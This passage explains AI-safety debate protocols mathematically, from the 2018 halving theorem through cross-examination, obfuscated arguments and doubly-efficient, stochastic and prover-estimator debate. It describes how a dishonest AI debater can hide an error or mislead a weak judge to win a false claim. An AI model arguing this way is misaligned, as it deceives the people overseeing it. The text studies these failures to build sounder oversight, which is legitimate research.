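Alice then has to name the state at the midpoint. Bob disputes the first or second half of the computation, and Alice names the state at the midpoint of that half. After s rounds one step is left, and the judge checks whether the machine's rules lead from the one state to the next. If Alice's claim is true, she names the real state at the midpoint, and her claims about both halves are true. If her claim is false, at least one half is false whatever state she names, and Bob disputes that half. So the side that is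 right at the start can stay right until the last step, as in the formula game.

With 1,000 bits of memory, the computation might run for about 10^301 steps. The debate takes 1,000 rounds, and Alice writes a 1,000-bit midpoint in each, so she writes about a million bits in total. In general, the length of the debate grows with the square of the memory.

Debates of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner by trying every possible debate in turn and keeping only the current one in memory. This would take exponential time but only polynomial space.

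Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. She must divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she puts four primes in 1–8 and three in 9–16. The lower half really has four, so Bob disputes the upper half. Alice says that 9–12 has two and 13–16 has one, and Bob disputes 9–12. She says that 9–10 has one and 11–12 has one, and Bob disputes 9–10. Alice must now name the prime, and she picks 9. The judge, who has only had to check her additions so far, sees that 9 is divisible by 3. For numbers of up to 1,000 bits, the debate needs about 1,000 halvings, and the judge still tests only one number.

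An honest Alice must know the real midpoint, so she has to run the computation for an exponential number of steps. This was Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main objection to the 2018 protocol when they designed a replacement in 2023.

The halving method also needs every step to have a single correct result. If the simulated process involves chance, a dishonest Alice can pick the random outcomes herself, so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely. Bob then has no false step to dispute. Irving and colleagues note that the theorem holds again if the random numbers are fixed as part of the question, but they think practical debaters probably could not learn to play the resulting game.

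They treat the comparison with complexity theory as an analogy and do not expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude that a weak judge does not, in principle, limit what debate can achieve. The limits would come from the models and how well people can train them.

### Other games with a referee

Feigenbaum's survey includes a version of this game in which coin tosses replace Bob. Alice has to answer random challenges, and the referee accepts a true claim with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3. This version also decides exactly the problems in PSPACE.

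Bob is still needed when the computation may depend on an oracle's answers, because that result is one of the single-prover theorems that fail in this case. Its proof rewrites each step as algebra, and there is no formula for a person's opinion. Halving still works because the judge checks only one step, which can be a question to the oracle.

In another family of games, called refereed games, the judge exchanges private messages with each side. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, summarise the main results, which Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian published in 1997. With one round of private questions and answers, these games decide exactly PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, they decide EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, which includes all of PSPACE. The extra rounds can take the games beyond PSPACE only because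 the messages are private, since an open debate with polynomially many rounds can decide only problems in PSPACE. But private messages also bring back the difficulty of Matching Pennies, and Feigenbaum stresses that the players must be able to choose their moves at random.

Cryptographers have used competing provers to check computations that customers outsource to cloud companies. In *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) consider a client with a weak computer who sends the same job to two or more servers. The client is guaranteed the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, even without knowing which. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a prototype, Quin, which handled ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the amount of computation. The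 honest server doesn't need unlimited power, because the client has asked for a computation that a server can run.

### Cross-examination

The judge in the 2018 theorem runs in polynomial time but could still have to read a million bits. Irving and colleagues pointed out that the theorem also holds for a judge who reads only a few statements at a time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked how little a judge can read and still always name the right winner.

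Their main tool is cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. They describe the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Here is a circuit with four gates:

```
inputs:   x1 = 1    x2 = 1    x3 = 0    x4 = 1    x5 = 1

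gate 1 =  x1 AND x2
gate 2 =  x3 AND x4
gate 3 =  gate 1 OR gate 2
gate 4 =  gate 3 AND x5        (the output)
```

The correct gate values are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the output is 1. Suppose Alice claims it is 0. She has to write down a value for every gate, and she might write 1, 0, 1, 0. Bob points to gate 4, because 1 AND 1 is not 0. If she changes gate 3 to 0 as well, gate 4 is consistent, but gate 3 is wrong, because 1 OR 0 is not 0. If she also changes gate 1 to 0, Bob points to gate 1, whose inputs are both 1. Alice can move the error to a different gate, but she cannot remove it without changing the inputs, which the judge can look up.

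The general proof works the same way. Alice claims that a circuit with s gates outputs 0 on the input x, and the judge knows how the gates are connected. The judge decides for Bob if the value Alice wrote at the gate Bob names does not follow from that gate's inputs, or if Bob names the output gate and Alice wrote 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

- If her claim is true, Alice writes the correct values. Every gate follows from its inputs and the output is 0, so Bob loses whichever gate he names.
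- If her claim is false and she wrote 1 at the output gate, Bob names that gate. If she wrote 0 there, at least one of her values is wrong. Going through the circuit from the inputs upwards, Bob finds the first wrong value. The inputs to that gate are correct, so the wrong value cannot follow from them, and he names that gate.

The judge needs log₂ s bits to read which gate Bob named. One more bit gives Alice's value for the gate, and two more give the values of its two inputs. The total is log₂ s + 3 bits.

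For the four-gate circuit this comes to five bits, which saves nothing, since the judge could have read the five inputs instead. For a circuit with a million gates, Alice writes a million bits, but the judge reads only about 23, because log₂ s is just under 20.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a protocol that doesn't require Alice to write everything out. The debaters start at the output gate and walk down the circuit. Suppose again that Alice claims an output of 0. At an AND gate she points to an input that she says is 0, and at an OR gate Bob points to an input that he says is 1. When they reach one of the original inputs, the judge looks it up. The judge reads the whole path, so the number of bits read is the circuit's depth plus one. This means less reading for shallow circuits, but if the million gates form a circuit 1,000 levels deep, the judge reads 1,001 bits instead of 23.

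### Debate Query Complexity

To compare protocols, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no function f, written DQC(f). It is the smallest number of bits a judge must be allowed to read, counting the question and the transcript, for some debate protocol to decide f correctly every time. The transcript can be any length. The cross-examination proof shows that DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3 whenever a circuit with s gates computes f.

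This bound is useful only if f has a reasonably small circuit, and the hardest problems in PSPACE may not have one. For these problems, Alice and Bob can debate the judge's check instead of f. They first hold the full debate from the 2018 theorem. The judge in that theorem would read the transcript and check it in polynomial time, so a circuit with polynomially many gates can do the same check. Alice writes out this check gate by gate, and Bob points to one gate. If the check takes n³ gates and the question is 1,000 bits long, there are a billion gates, and the real judge reads 33 bits.

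The logarithm of any fixed power of n is a constant times log n, so every problem in PSPACE needs only O(log n) queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the functions that need only O(log n) queries are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" adds a polynomial-length hint that may depend only on the input's length. The hint is necessary because a circuit handles only one input length, and there may be no single program that produces the circuits for all lengths.

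The proof in the other direction starts from a judge who reads only a·log₂ n bits. Even if the judge chooses where to look based on the bits already read, there are fewer than nᵃ places the judge could ever look. The debaters can skip any round the judge could never read, because each can imagine the other side's reply, so the debate shrinks to polynomial length. The hint is a table of polynomial size that lists where the judge looks next and what the verdict is.

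The same counting shows that the judge cannot do much better. A judge who reads ℓ bits has at most 2^ℓ − 1 possible places to look. A bit of the question that is not among them cannot affect the verdict rule or which debater has the winning strategy. So for a function that depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read more than log₂ n bits. This limit falls by only three bits if the judge may choose at random where to look and be wrong up to a third of the time.

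Earlier, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, proved that a judge who tosses O(log n) coins can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate, however long the question is. This works because the debaters write their messages in a code that spreads the evidence of any error widely. The result is consistent with the limit above because the judge can also read the entire question, and those bits are not counted, whereas Debate Query Complexity counts bits of the question and bits of the transcript equally.

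Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum for a function that depends on every bit, and the upper bound rises with the size of the judge's check. For a question that long, a check with n³ gates would have 10^18 of them, and the judge would read 63 bits, which is still very few. The count leaves out the effort of knowing the circuit, since the judge must know what kind of gate Bob has named and where its inputs are.

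### A verdict that depends on one check

For a million-gate circuit, the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty of them identify a gate, and the other three, the gate's two inputs and its output, decide the debate. Suppose Alice has written out the whole computation correctly, and Bob names an AND gate whose inputs and output are all 1. If the judge misreads any one of those three bits, the gate seems wrong and Alice loses. The other 999,999 gates are also correct, but they can't make up for the mistake because the judge never reads them.

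In the debates these protocols are meant for, the last step may be harder to judge than an AND gate, such as whether one clause of a contract contradicts another or whether a published study supports a claim. Irving and colleagues were confident that narrowing a dispute to one consideration works when the considerations combine simply, as by addition in the prime count, but they were unsure whether it gives the right result in general. Even where it does, the proofs do not establish that the judge's last answer is correct. They define the correct answer as the one given by H, or by the oracle that stands in for a person, so the honest debater is guaranteed to win only by that definition.

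## When the debaters cannot find the error either

Cross-examination works only if Bob can find the step where Alice went wrong. When his computing power is limited, a dishonest Alice can defeat him with an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither of them can find.

### How the problem came up

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics problems in front of judges who found the problems hard. Dishonest debaters discovered several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Evasive debaters now had to commit to explicit lists of claims. If a debater relied on vague wording, a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate had to explain what the words meant. Even after all the changes, a dishonest debater could still win by giving a long argument made of plausible steps. The honest debater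 knew that the conclusion was false but could not say which step was wrong.

Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct such arguments. Alice picks a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She asserts the sub-claim and that it implies her answer, then defends each assertion in the same way.

The recipe is easiest to follow in logic. Let F be a false claim, and let A be a statement that neither debater knows to be true or false. Alice asserts A and "if A then F". If A is false, her first assertion is wrong. If A is true, her second is wrong, because F is false. So exactly one of them is wrong, but Bob could say which only if he knew whether A was true. To defend A, Alice picks another unknown statement B and asserts "if B then A" and "if (if B then A), then A". She defends "if A then F" in the same way,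 using a third unknown statement. There are now four assertions, and after ten rounds there are 1,024, but in each case only one is wrong.

Bob can still object that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob can make the same objection to a true argument. Suppose the judge checks ten random steps of an argument with 1,000 steps. If the argument is sound, all ten are correct. If one step is wrong, all ten are still correct 99 per cent of the time. Accepting Bob's general objection lets him defeat long true arguments, so the protocol is no longer complete, but rejecting it lets Alice win with false ones, so the protocol is no longer sound.

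Barnes and Christiano found no reliable difference in how honest and false arguments looked in the physics debates. Honest arguments were also long. Two of them had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure about a leaf to side with the honest debater. An expert may sense that an opponent's approach is needlessly messy, but this intuition comes from having solved many similar problems and is hard to justify to a judge step by step.

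### A number with a hidden factor

Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 has no prime factor up to 92. This amounts to claiming that 8,633 is prime, because a number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 8,633 is just under 93.

Bob can refute this without finding a factor. If an odd number N is prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,633 the remainder is 7,020, so there must be a factor, but the test doesn't show where it is. Alice now splits her claim into four: no factor in 2–23, none in 24–46, none in 47–69 and none in 70–92. Bob knows at least one of these is false. With numbers this small, he can try the divisors one by one until he reaches 89 (8,633 is 89 × 97).

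Let N have 2,048 bits and be the product of two secret primes of 1,024 bits each. The remainder test still takes only about 2,000 squarings, but assume that neither debater can find the factors. Alice claims that N has no factor up to its square root. She splits the range so that, as far as anyone knows, the smaller factor is equally likely to be in either part, and claims that neither part contains a factor. Bob has to guess which part to dispute. If he guesses wrong, the debate continues over a range that has no factor, and Alice wins. It takes about 1,000 rounds to get down to a single number, which the judge can easily check by division, and Bob's chance of guessing right every time is about one in 10^301.

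Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with a similar example but doubted that it would defeat debate in practice. The honest side could explain to the judge that testing whether a number is prime is easy but finding its factors is hard, so Bob's failure to find the false range proves little. They saw no equivalent explanation for the physics arguments.

The example also depends on factoring being hard, which is less certain than it used to be. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that 2,048-bit keys remained secure. Three weeks later, Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) covered unconfirmed rumours of a much faster factoring method. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate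 and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). A fast factoring method would let Bob win this debate, but it would not help him with the physics arguments, which don't rely on factoring.

### Debaters who can redo the work

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid obfuscated arguments by limiting what Alice may argue. In their doubly-efficient debate protocol, first posted in 2023, the parties agree beforehand on a procedure M. M is a set of instructions, some of which call for a human judgement, and it takes T steps, where T is polynomial in the length of the question. Alice claims that M outputs yes.

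In the deterministic version, the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice runs M, predicting the judge's answer wherever M needs one. Bob then cross-examines her on the run, and checking the step he disputes takes at most one human judgement.

Bob can always find the error because an honest debater needs only time proportional to T log T, which is slightly more than M itself takes. "Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both have limited work to do. For these problems, the dishonest debater loses every time, even with unlimited computing power.

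There is also a deterministic version without cross-examination, which repeatedly splits the computation in half, as in the 2018 theorem. The honest debaters can now find the midpoints because T is polynomial. The judge must read about log T snapshots of M's memory, which is more than with cross-examination, but still needs only a constant number of human judgements.

In the factoring example, M could be a standard primality test. If Alice falsely claims that N is prime, she has to write out a run of that test, and Bob can repeat it and find her mistake. She cannot switch to an argument about ranges. The parties also could not choose "try every divisor" as M, since nobody could finish it.

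Some problems have solutions that are hard to find but feasible to check. For these, Alice first writes down a proposed solution, called a witness, and M is the procedure that checks it. To show that N has a factor in some range, she can name the factor. To show that N has no factor in that range, she could list all of N's prime factors, but neither debater knows them. The guarantee assumes that an honest Alice already has a witness, and the protocol doesn't help her find one.

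This comes close to a limit described earlier by Barnes and Christiano, who argued that polynomial-time debaters can establish only conclusions in a class called MA. This class contains the problems whose witnesses a polynomial-time checker can verify using random numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for witnesses covers such problems if the check is stable in a sense defined below.

### A judge whose answers vary

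People often disagree about whether a study is flawed or a sentence is misleading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also model a judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. Each question then has some probability of being answered yes, so M's final answer is random too. Alice claims that M's answer is yes with probability at least 2/3. The theorem assumes that if she is wrong, this probability is below 1/3, so it does not apply to questions where the probability is between 1/3 and 2/3.

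Their example is a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions tell the reviewer to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice can no longer predict a single correct answer for each study, so she gives a probability. The debate goes through M step by step:

1. Alice states the probability p that the next bit M writes is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on. For one study, she might say that 3/4 of people would call it clearly flawed.
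2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. Independent copies of the debaters do this, so neither number can depend on the other.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is at most p, the next bit is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks that p is wrong.

If Alice's number is 0.62 and Bob's is 0.85, the sum is 1.47 and the result is 0.47. This is below 0.75, so the debate continues as if a person had called the study flawed. If either number is truly random, so is the result, whatever the other debater chose. Alice therefore can't pick convenient outcomes, which was the weakness of the 2018 protocol when a process involved chance.

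If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit determines the winner. If he stops it, the judge looks only at the disputed step and collects r independent judgements on that question. Bob wins if the share of yes answers differs from p by at least 1/(4d), where d is a precision parameter. Otherwise Alice wins.

Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if she is honest and her claim is true, and at most 2/5 if she is dishonest and her claim is false. Even at 3/5, the majority result of about 65 debates is right 95 per cent of the time.

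*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves this version correct in the proof-checking language Lean. Its proof uses slightly different constants and takes the random numbers from an outside source instead of the debaters.

### Why small errors must stay small

Alice's estimates will never be perfect, and a dishonest Alice can shift each one slightly without getting caught (Holland and colleagues use this freedom to study debaters with hidden aims). Over a million steps, errors too small to detect could add up and reverse the result. The theorem therefore requires M to be K-Lipschitz. This means that if the judge's probability of answering yes changes by at most δ on every question, the probability that M outputs yes changes by less than Kδ.

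Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two ways of summarising a set of yes-or-no answers, by their average and by whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. The average is stable. If M picks one of 1,000 people at random and reports their answer, shifting everybody's probability by 0.001 shifts M's by at most 0.001, so K is essentially 1. Whether the count is odd or even is much less stable. If all 1,000 answers were certain and each now has a 0.1 per cent chance of flipping, the result changes with a probability of about 43 per cent, so K has to be more than 400. With even smaller errors, the required K approaches 1,000.

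The parameters are d = 150K, rounded up, and r = 192 d² log 100. With this d, errors of up to 1/d in the estimates change M's probability of a yes by at most 1/150, so for a true claim that probability is still at least 2/3 − 1/150. Multiplying this by 49/50 twice, to allow for unlucky samples, gives about 0.63, just above the promised 3/5.

### Twenty million opinions on one study

When K is 1, d is 150 and d² is 22,500. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm, but in their proof they cancel it against a power of e, which works only for natural logarithms. So r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million judgements. Holland and colleagues repeat the formula in a paper that defines its logarithms as base two, which would make r about 28.7 million.

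| K | d | Gap at which Bob wins | Judgements of the disputed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 1/600 | 19.9 million |
| 10 | 1,500 | 1/6,000 | 2 billion |
| 1,000 | 150,000 | 1/600,000 | 20 trillion |

In the caffeine example, this means asking almost 20 million people whether one study is clearly flawed. Alice wins if between about 74.8 and 75.2 per cent of them say yes. At a minute each, the answers would take about 166 years of full-time work.

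The number of judgements is this large partly because the constants are generous. A standard statistical approximation reduces it to about two million for the same test. Most of what remains is due to the precision of 1/600, because halving the permitted gap quadruples the number of judgements.

The theorem's main achievement is that r does not depend on T when K is fixed. Settling the disputed step then takes the same number of human judgements whether M has a billion steps or a trillion. But people could also carry out M themselves, which takes at most T judgements. With these constants and K equal to 1, the debate saves human effort only if M calls for more than about 20 million human judgements. A literature review that needs a few thousand takes much less effort by hand. If K grows as fast as the square root of T, the debate saves no effort, however many steps M has.

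The debaters also have to run many simulations. In the proof, each honest debater estimates every step's probability from 192 d² log(100T) simulated judgements. If M has a million steps, all of them questions to the judge, that comes to about 80 trillion. This is still polynomial, and a model that could state accurate probabilities directly would avoid the sampling, but the theorem is not a practical procedure for collecting human feedback. The deterministic version needs at most one judgement, but only if everyone would answer the question the same way.

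### Arguments too long to write out

Doubly-efficient debate covers problems for which a person with enough time could check every step of the full argument. The argument must also be short enough for the debaters to write out, and they must be able to predict human judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption may overestimate AI systems' abilities.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. Requiring equal ability is too strong for this protocol, since an honest debater who can run M beats an opponent with unlimited power. The objection about truthfulness is fair, because if Alice lies and Bob says nothing, nobody catches her. The paper's protocols don't need Bob when a small fraction of wrong judgements would not change M's result. If the result stays the same with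 up to 1 per cent of judgements wrong, Alice has to falsify more than that to change it, and 500 random checks would catch her over 99 per cent of the time. The full protocols also have to confirm that she asked the right questions. If the result depends on every judgement, the judge would have to check them all, whereas in the deterministic version of debate Bob can still point to the one wrong answer.

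The more serious gap arises when a model can answer a question correctly but cannot spell out why the answer is right. It may answer quickly using patterns learned from an enormous amount of text, while an argument that a person could follow step by step would be far too long to write. Barnes and Christiano noticed the same thing with human experts, who can justifiably be 90 per cent sure of many more things than they can prove to a layperson.

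*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post from 2024, considers an obvious remedy that ends up bringing obfuscated arguments back. Suppose Alice has an argument of 1,000 steps that only the models understand, and each step expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. She writes the short argument, Bob picks a step, and she expands only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But she can fill the short argument with claims that neither debater can settle, such as "N has no factor in this range". Bob then doesn't know which one to pick, and checking them all takes a million steps again.

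The post also suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can really answer such questions. He multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the result. Because he knows the answer, he can expose her if she bluffs. This requires Bob to make up problems with known solutions that Alice cannot tell from the real ones, which is easy for factoring but not in general. For example, nobody can work backwards from the output of a cryptographic hash function to its input. If the puzzle is to find an input that produces a given output, Bob can create a test by choosing an input and computing its output, but not if the rules fix the output in advance.

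Brown-Cohen and colleagues' next protocol took a different approach and accepted only arguments that a few wrong steps cannot overturn.

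## Arguments that do not hang on a single step

An obfuscated argument works because a single hidden error is enough to make its conclusion false. If a conclusion could still hold despite a few errors, an argument for a false conclusion would need many, and many errors are hard to hide. In the research-paper debate, Alice's claim holds if most of the 99 papers support it, and she marks 66 as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 marks are wrong. Even without knowing which marks are wrong, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26 per cent, of finding a wrong one.

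Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras built a protocol on this idea in 2025. In 2026, Li and colleagues introduced a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee.

### Bob gives odds instead of finding the error

The 2025 protocol, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduced, no longer requires Bob to say where Alice went wrong. Bob, the "estimator", says how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice, the "prover", has to find a probability that is off. A debate with d rounds goes as follows:

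1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small opening reward if a random draw with that probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to the sub-claims. He may link them, for instance by saying that exactly one is false.
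4. A random draw picks a set of answers using Bob's probabilities, and an agreed rule turns them into an answer to the claim, 1 for yes or 0 for no. If Alice said "too low", she earns this answer minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse. Bob's reward is always the negative of hers.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues from step 2. After d rounds, the judge answers the remaining sub-claim, and that answer replaces the random draw.

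Step 4 tests whether Bob's new probabilities fit his old one. If they do, Alice earns nothing on average, whatever she said.

In the factoring example, Bob had to guess which half of the range hid a factor of N. Now he says that exactly one of the two sub-claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which is consistent with his earlier statement that the whole claim is false. Alice picks a half, but she does not know whether his probability for it is too high or too low either. After about 1,000 rounds, a single number is left, and Bob gives it about a one in 10^301 chance of being the factor. The judge finds that it is not a factor, but Alice earns almost nothing because Bob's probability was so close to correct.

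For other arguments, Bob needs probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth. The proof constructs them step by step, starting with the same probability for every combination of answers. If some test that consults Alice's strategy can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the true answers, the construction adjusts the probabilities in the direction the test reveals. Each adjustment makes measurable progress, so the process must end. The number of steps depends on the number of combinations and the precision Bob wants, not on how hard the sub-claims are.

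The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists who needs moderately more computing power than Alice, but it doesn't show how to build him, because the adjustments use the true answers. Training would have to find him by other means. The extra computing power is also guaranteed to be moderate only if each split has few sub-claims. The bound on Bob's size contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about 10^89 when q is 99.

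### Why the argument must be stable

Bob can also be dishonest. If Alice's claim is true, he might deny it and make his probability for each sub-claim only slightly wrong, so that no single error is noticeable. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is ρ-stable. This means that if Bob's probability for each sub-claim is off by at most ε, the resulting probability for the claim is off by at most ρε.

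Suppose ρ is 4 and the debate has three rounds. The rewards grow by a factor of 4 at each stage, from 1/256 for the opening claim to 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 for the three rounds and 1 for the judge's answer. Bob gives Alice's true claim a probability of 0, which deprives her of the opening 1/256. If he then tells the truth about the sub-claims, his new probabilities contradict his old one and he loses 1/64. To avoid this, he has to get at least one sub-claim wrong by at least 1/4, and Alice picks that one. If he keeps his probabilities consistent, he must be off by at least 1/16 on some sub-claim in the next round and 1/64 in the last. The judge's answer then reveals the error, and he still loses 1/64, four times what he gained.

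The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly. It limited the error in each sub-claim's conditional probability, meaning its probability given the answers to the earlier sub-claims. Lijie Chen, Li and Xun found that this broke the main theorem. They joined as authors, and the July 2026 revision limits the error in each sub-claim's overall probability instead.

The difference matters because Bob can make his errors occur together. Suppose he gives each of the 66 supporting papers a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 59 papers are correct in a typical draw, and the majority almost never changes. But he can instead make 17 papers wrong at once in 39 per cent of draws and none wrong in the rest. Each paper is still wrong only 10 per cent of the time, but the majority flips in 39 per cent of draws.

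### Right on average

An honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob if her argument is stable and she can answer every sub-claim correctly. For any other Alice, some Bob can limit her average earnings to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. If she answers about 90 per cent correctly, that Bob can limit her to about 90 per cent of what the honest Alice is guaranteed.

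This guarantee holds on average over a distribution of questions, not for each question separately. It gives Alice a reason to be honest in training, but the outcome of a single debate may not show who was right.

The guarantee also depends on which debater commits to a strategy first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower plays the best response to it. The leader's strategy must be the one that gives the leader the best outcome, given that response. Alice has to lead here because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from hers.

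In such an equilibrium, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. This holds even if the debaters play only approximately optimally, but the approximation has to be very close. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 1 per cent, Alice is right more than 95 per cent of the time if neither debater could gain as much as 1/25,600 by changing strategy. The judge's answer alone can shift a debater's reward by up to 1, so training would have to detect a tiny difference in very noisy rewards. The paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces a nearly optimal reply. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on this protocol and did not get truthful reasoning.

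### Fractional block sensitivity

Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen based their protocol on the fact that ρ-stability is the same as a known property of yes-or-no functions. Let f be the rule that turns Alice's marks z on the sub-claims into an answer. A set of marks is a sensitive block if flipping all of them changes that answer. If Alice defends a false claim, her wrong marks form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the answer.

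The fractional block sensitivity of f at z is the solution of a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. It gives each sensitive block B a weight w_B:

maximise Σ w_B, where every w_B ≥ 0 and the blocks containing any one mark have a total weight of at most 1.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives a weight tᵢ to each mark instead:

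minimise Σ tᵢ, where every tᵢ ≥ 0 and the marks in any sensitive block have a total weight of at least 1.

The two programs share an optimum, ρ, and describe a game of hide-and-seek in which both players choose at random, as in Matching Pennies. Dividing the weights w_B by ρ gives a liar the best probabilities for choosing which marks to falsify, so that no mark is false with probability above 1/ρ. Dividing the weights tᵢ by ρ gives Bob the best probabilities for choosing a mark to inspect, so that he inspects a false mark with probability at least 1/ρ, whatever the lie.

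For example, suppose a claim holds if a dataset is genuine and at least two of three analyses of it are correct, and Alice marks all four sub-claims true. The smallest sensitive blocks are the dataset alone and any two of the analyses. The dual gives the dataset a weight of 1 and each analysis 1/2, so ρ is 2.5. Bob inspects the dataset 40 per cent of the time and each analysis 20 per cent. If the claim is false, he has at least a 40 per cent chance of finding a false mark, whichever sub-claims Alice lied about.

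The measure is older than its use in debate. According to *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni and Tal, 2016), Tal and, independently, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan introduced it and showed that it matches, up to a constant factor, the randomized certificate complexity that Scott Aaronson had defined earlier. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013) explains that this is the number of bits read by a checker who expects a particular string, reads bits of the input at random and rejects if any differs from that string. In the terms of *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016), the liar's program is a fractional packing of blocks and Bob's is a fractional hitting set.

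### One round of play

Before the debate, the parties agree on a depth d, a limit ρ and a rule for combining sub-claims. A person must be able to confirm that correct answers to the sub-claims would give the correct answer to the claim, and the rule rejects any split where this is unclear. Each round of Li and colleagues' protocol then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim and marks each sub-claim true or false. She loses if her marks do not produce the answer she is defending.
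2. Bob solves the dual program for her marks. Alice loses if the result is above ρ.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. Alice must defend her mark on it in the next round.

After d rounds, the judge answers the sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if the answer agrees with her mark.

An honest Alice always wins if she can split the claim so that she can answer every sub-claim and the correct marks never exceed the limit. Her marks then pass both checks in every round, and the judge's answer agrees with her last mark. She only has to mark the sub-claims along the path that Bob chooses. With three rounds of 99 sub-claims, she makes 297 marks, although the full tree has 970,299 leaves.

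Now suppose Alice defends a false answer. In each round, she either fails a check and loses at once or passes both. If she passes, her wrong marks form a sensitive block, which the dual gives a total weight of at least 1. The weights sum to at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong mark with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice is again defending a false answer in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. If she is still defending a false answer after d rounds, the judge's answer contradicts her and she loses. She therefore loses with probability at least ρ^(−d).

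This chance can be small, so the parties repeat the debate, and Alice must win every run. An honest Alice is still certain to win them all if the judge answers every leaf correctly.

Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims. The proof never uses his opinion of the sub-claims themselves. Alice may have unlimited computing power here, but in prover-estimator debate she and Bob have to be similar. Irving acknowledged in reply to a comment that the prover-estimator guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger model than Bob or a very different one.

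Bob's calculation can still be difficult, because the dual has one constraint for each sensitive block and 99 marks have about 6 × 10^29 subsets. For a majority vote, the solution is simple because every mark on the winning side gets the same weight.

### From 99 papers to 50

In the research-paper debate, each of the smallest sensitive blocks consists of 17 of the 66 papers that Alice marked true. Bob gives each of these 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and ignores the rest, so ρ = 66/17, or about 3.88. Suppose the debate has three rounds and every split has the same shape. One run then catches a lie with a probability of at least (17/66)³, or about 1.7 per cent. Over 174 runs, the probability of catching it at least once rises to at least 95 per cent, and the judge answers 174 leaf questions instead of 970,299.

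The cost depends heavily on how large a majority Alice claims:

| Papers marked true | False marks needed for a lie | ρ | Chance that one run catches it | Runs for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 12.9% | 22 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.58 | 5.8% | 50 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 1.7% | 174 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.17 | 0.13% | about 2,300 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| 99, and all must be true | 1 | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

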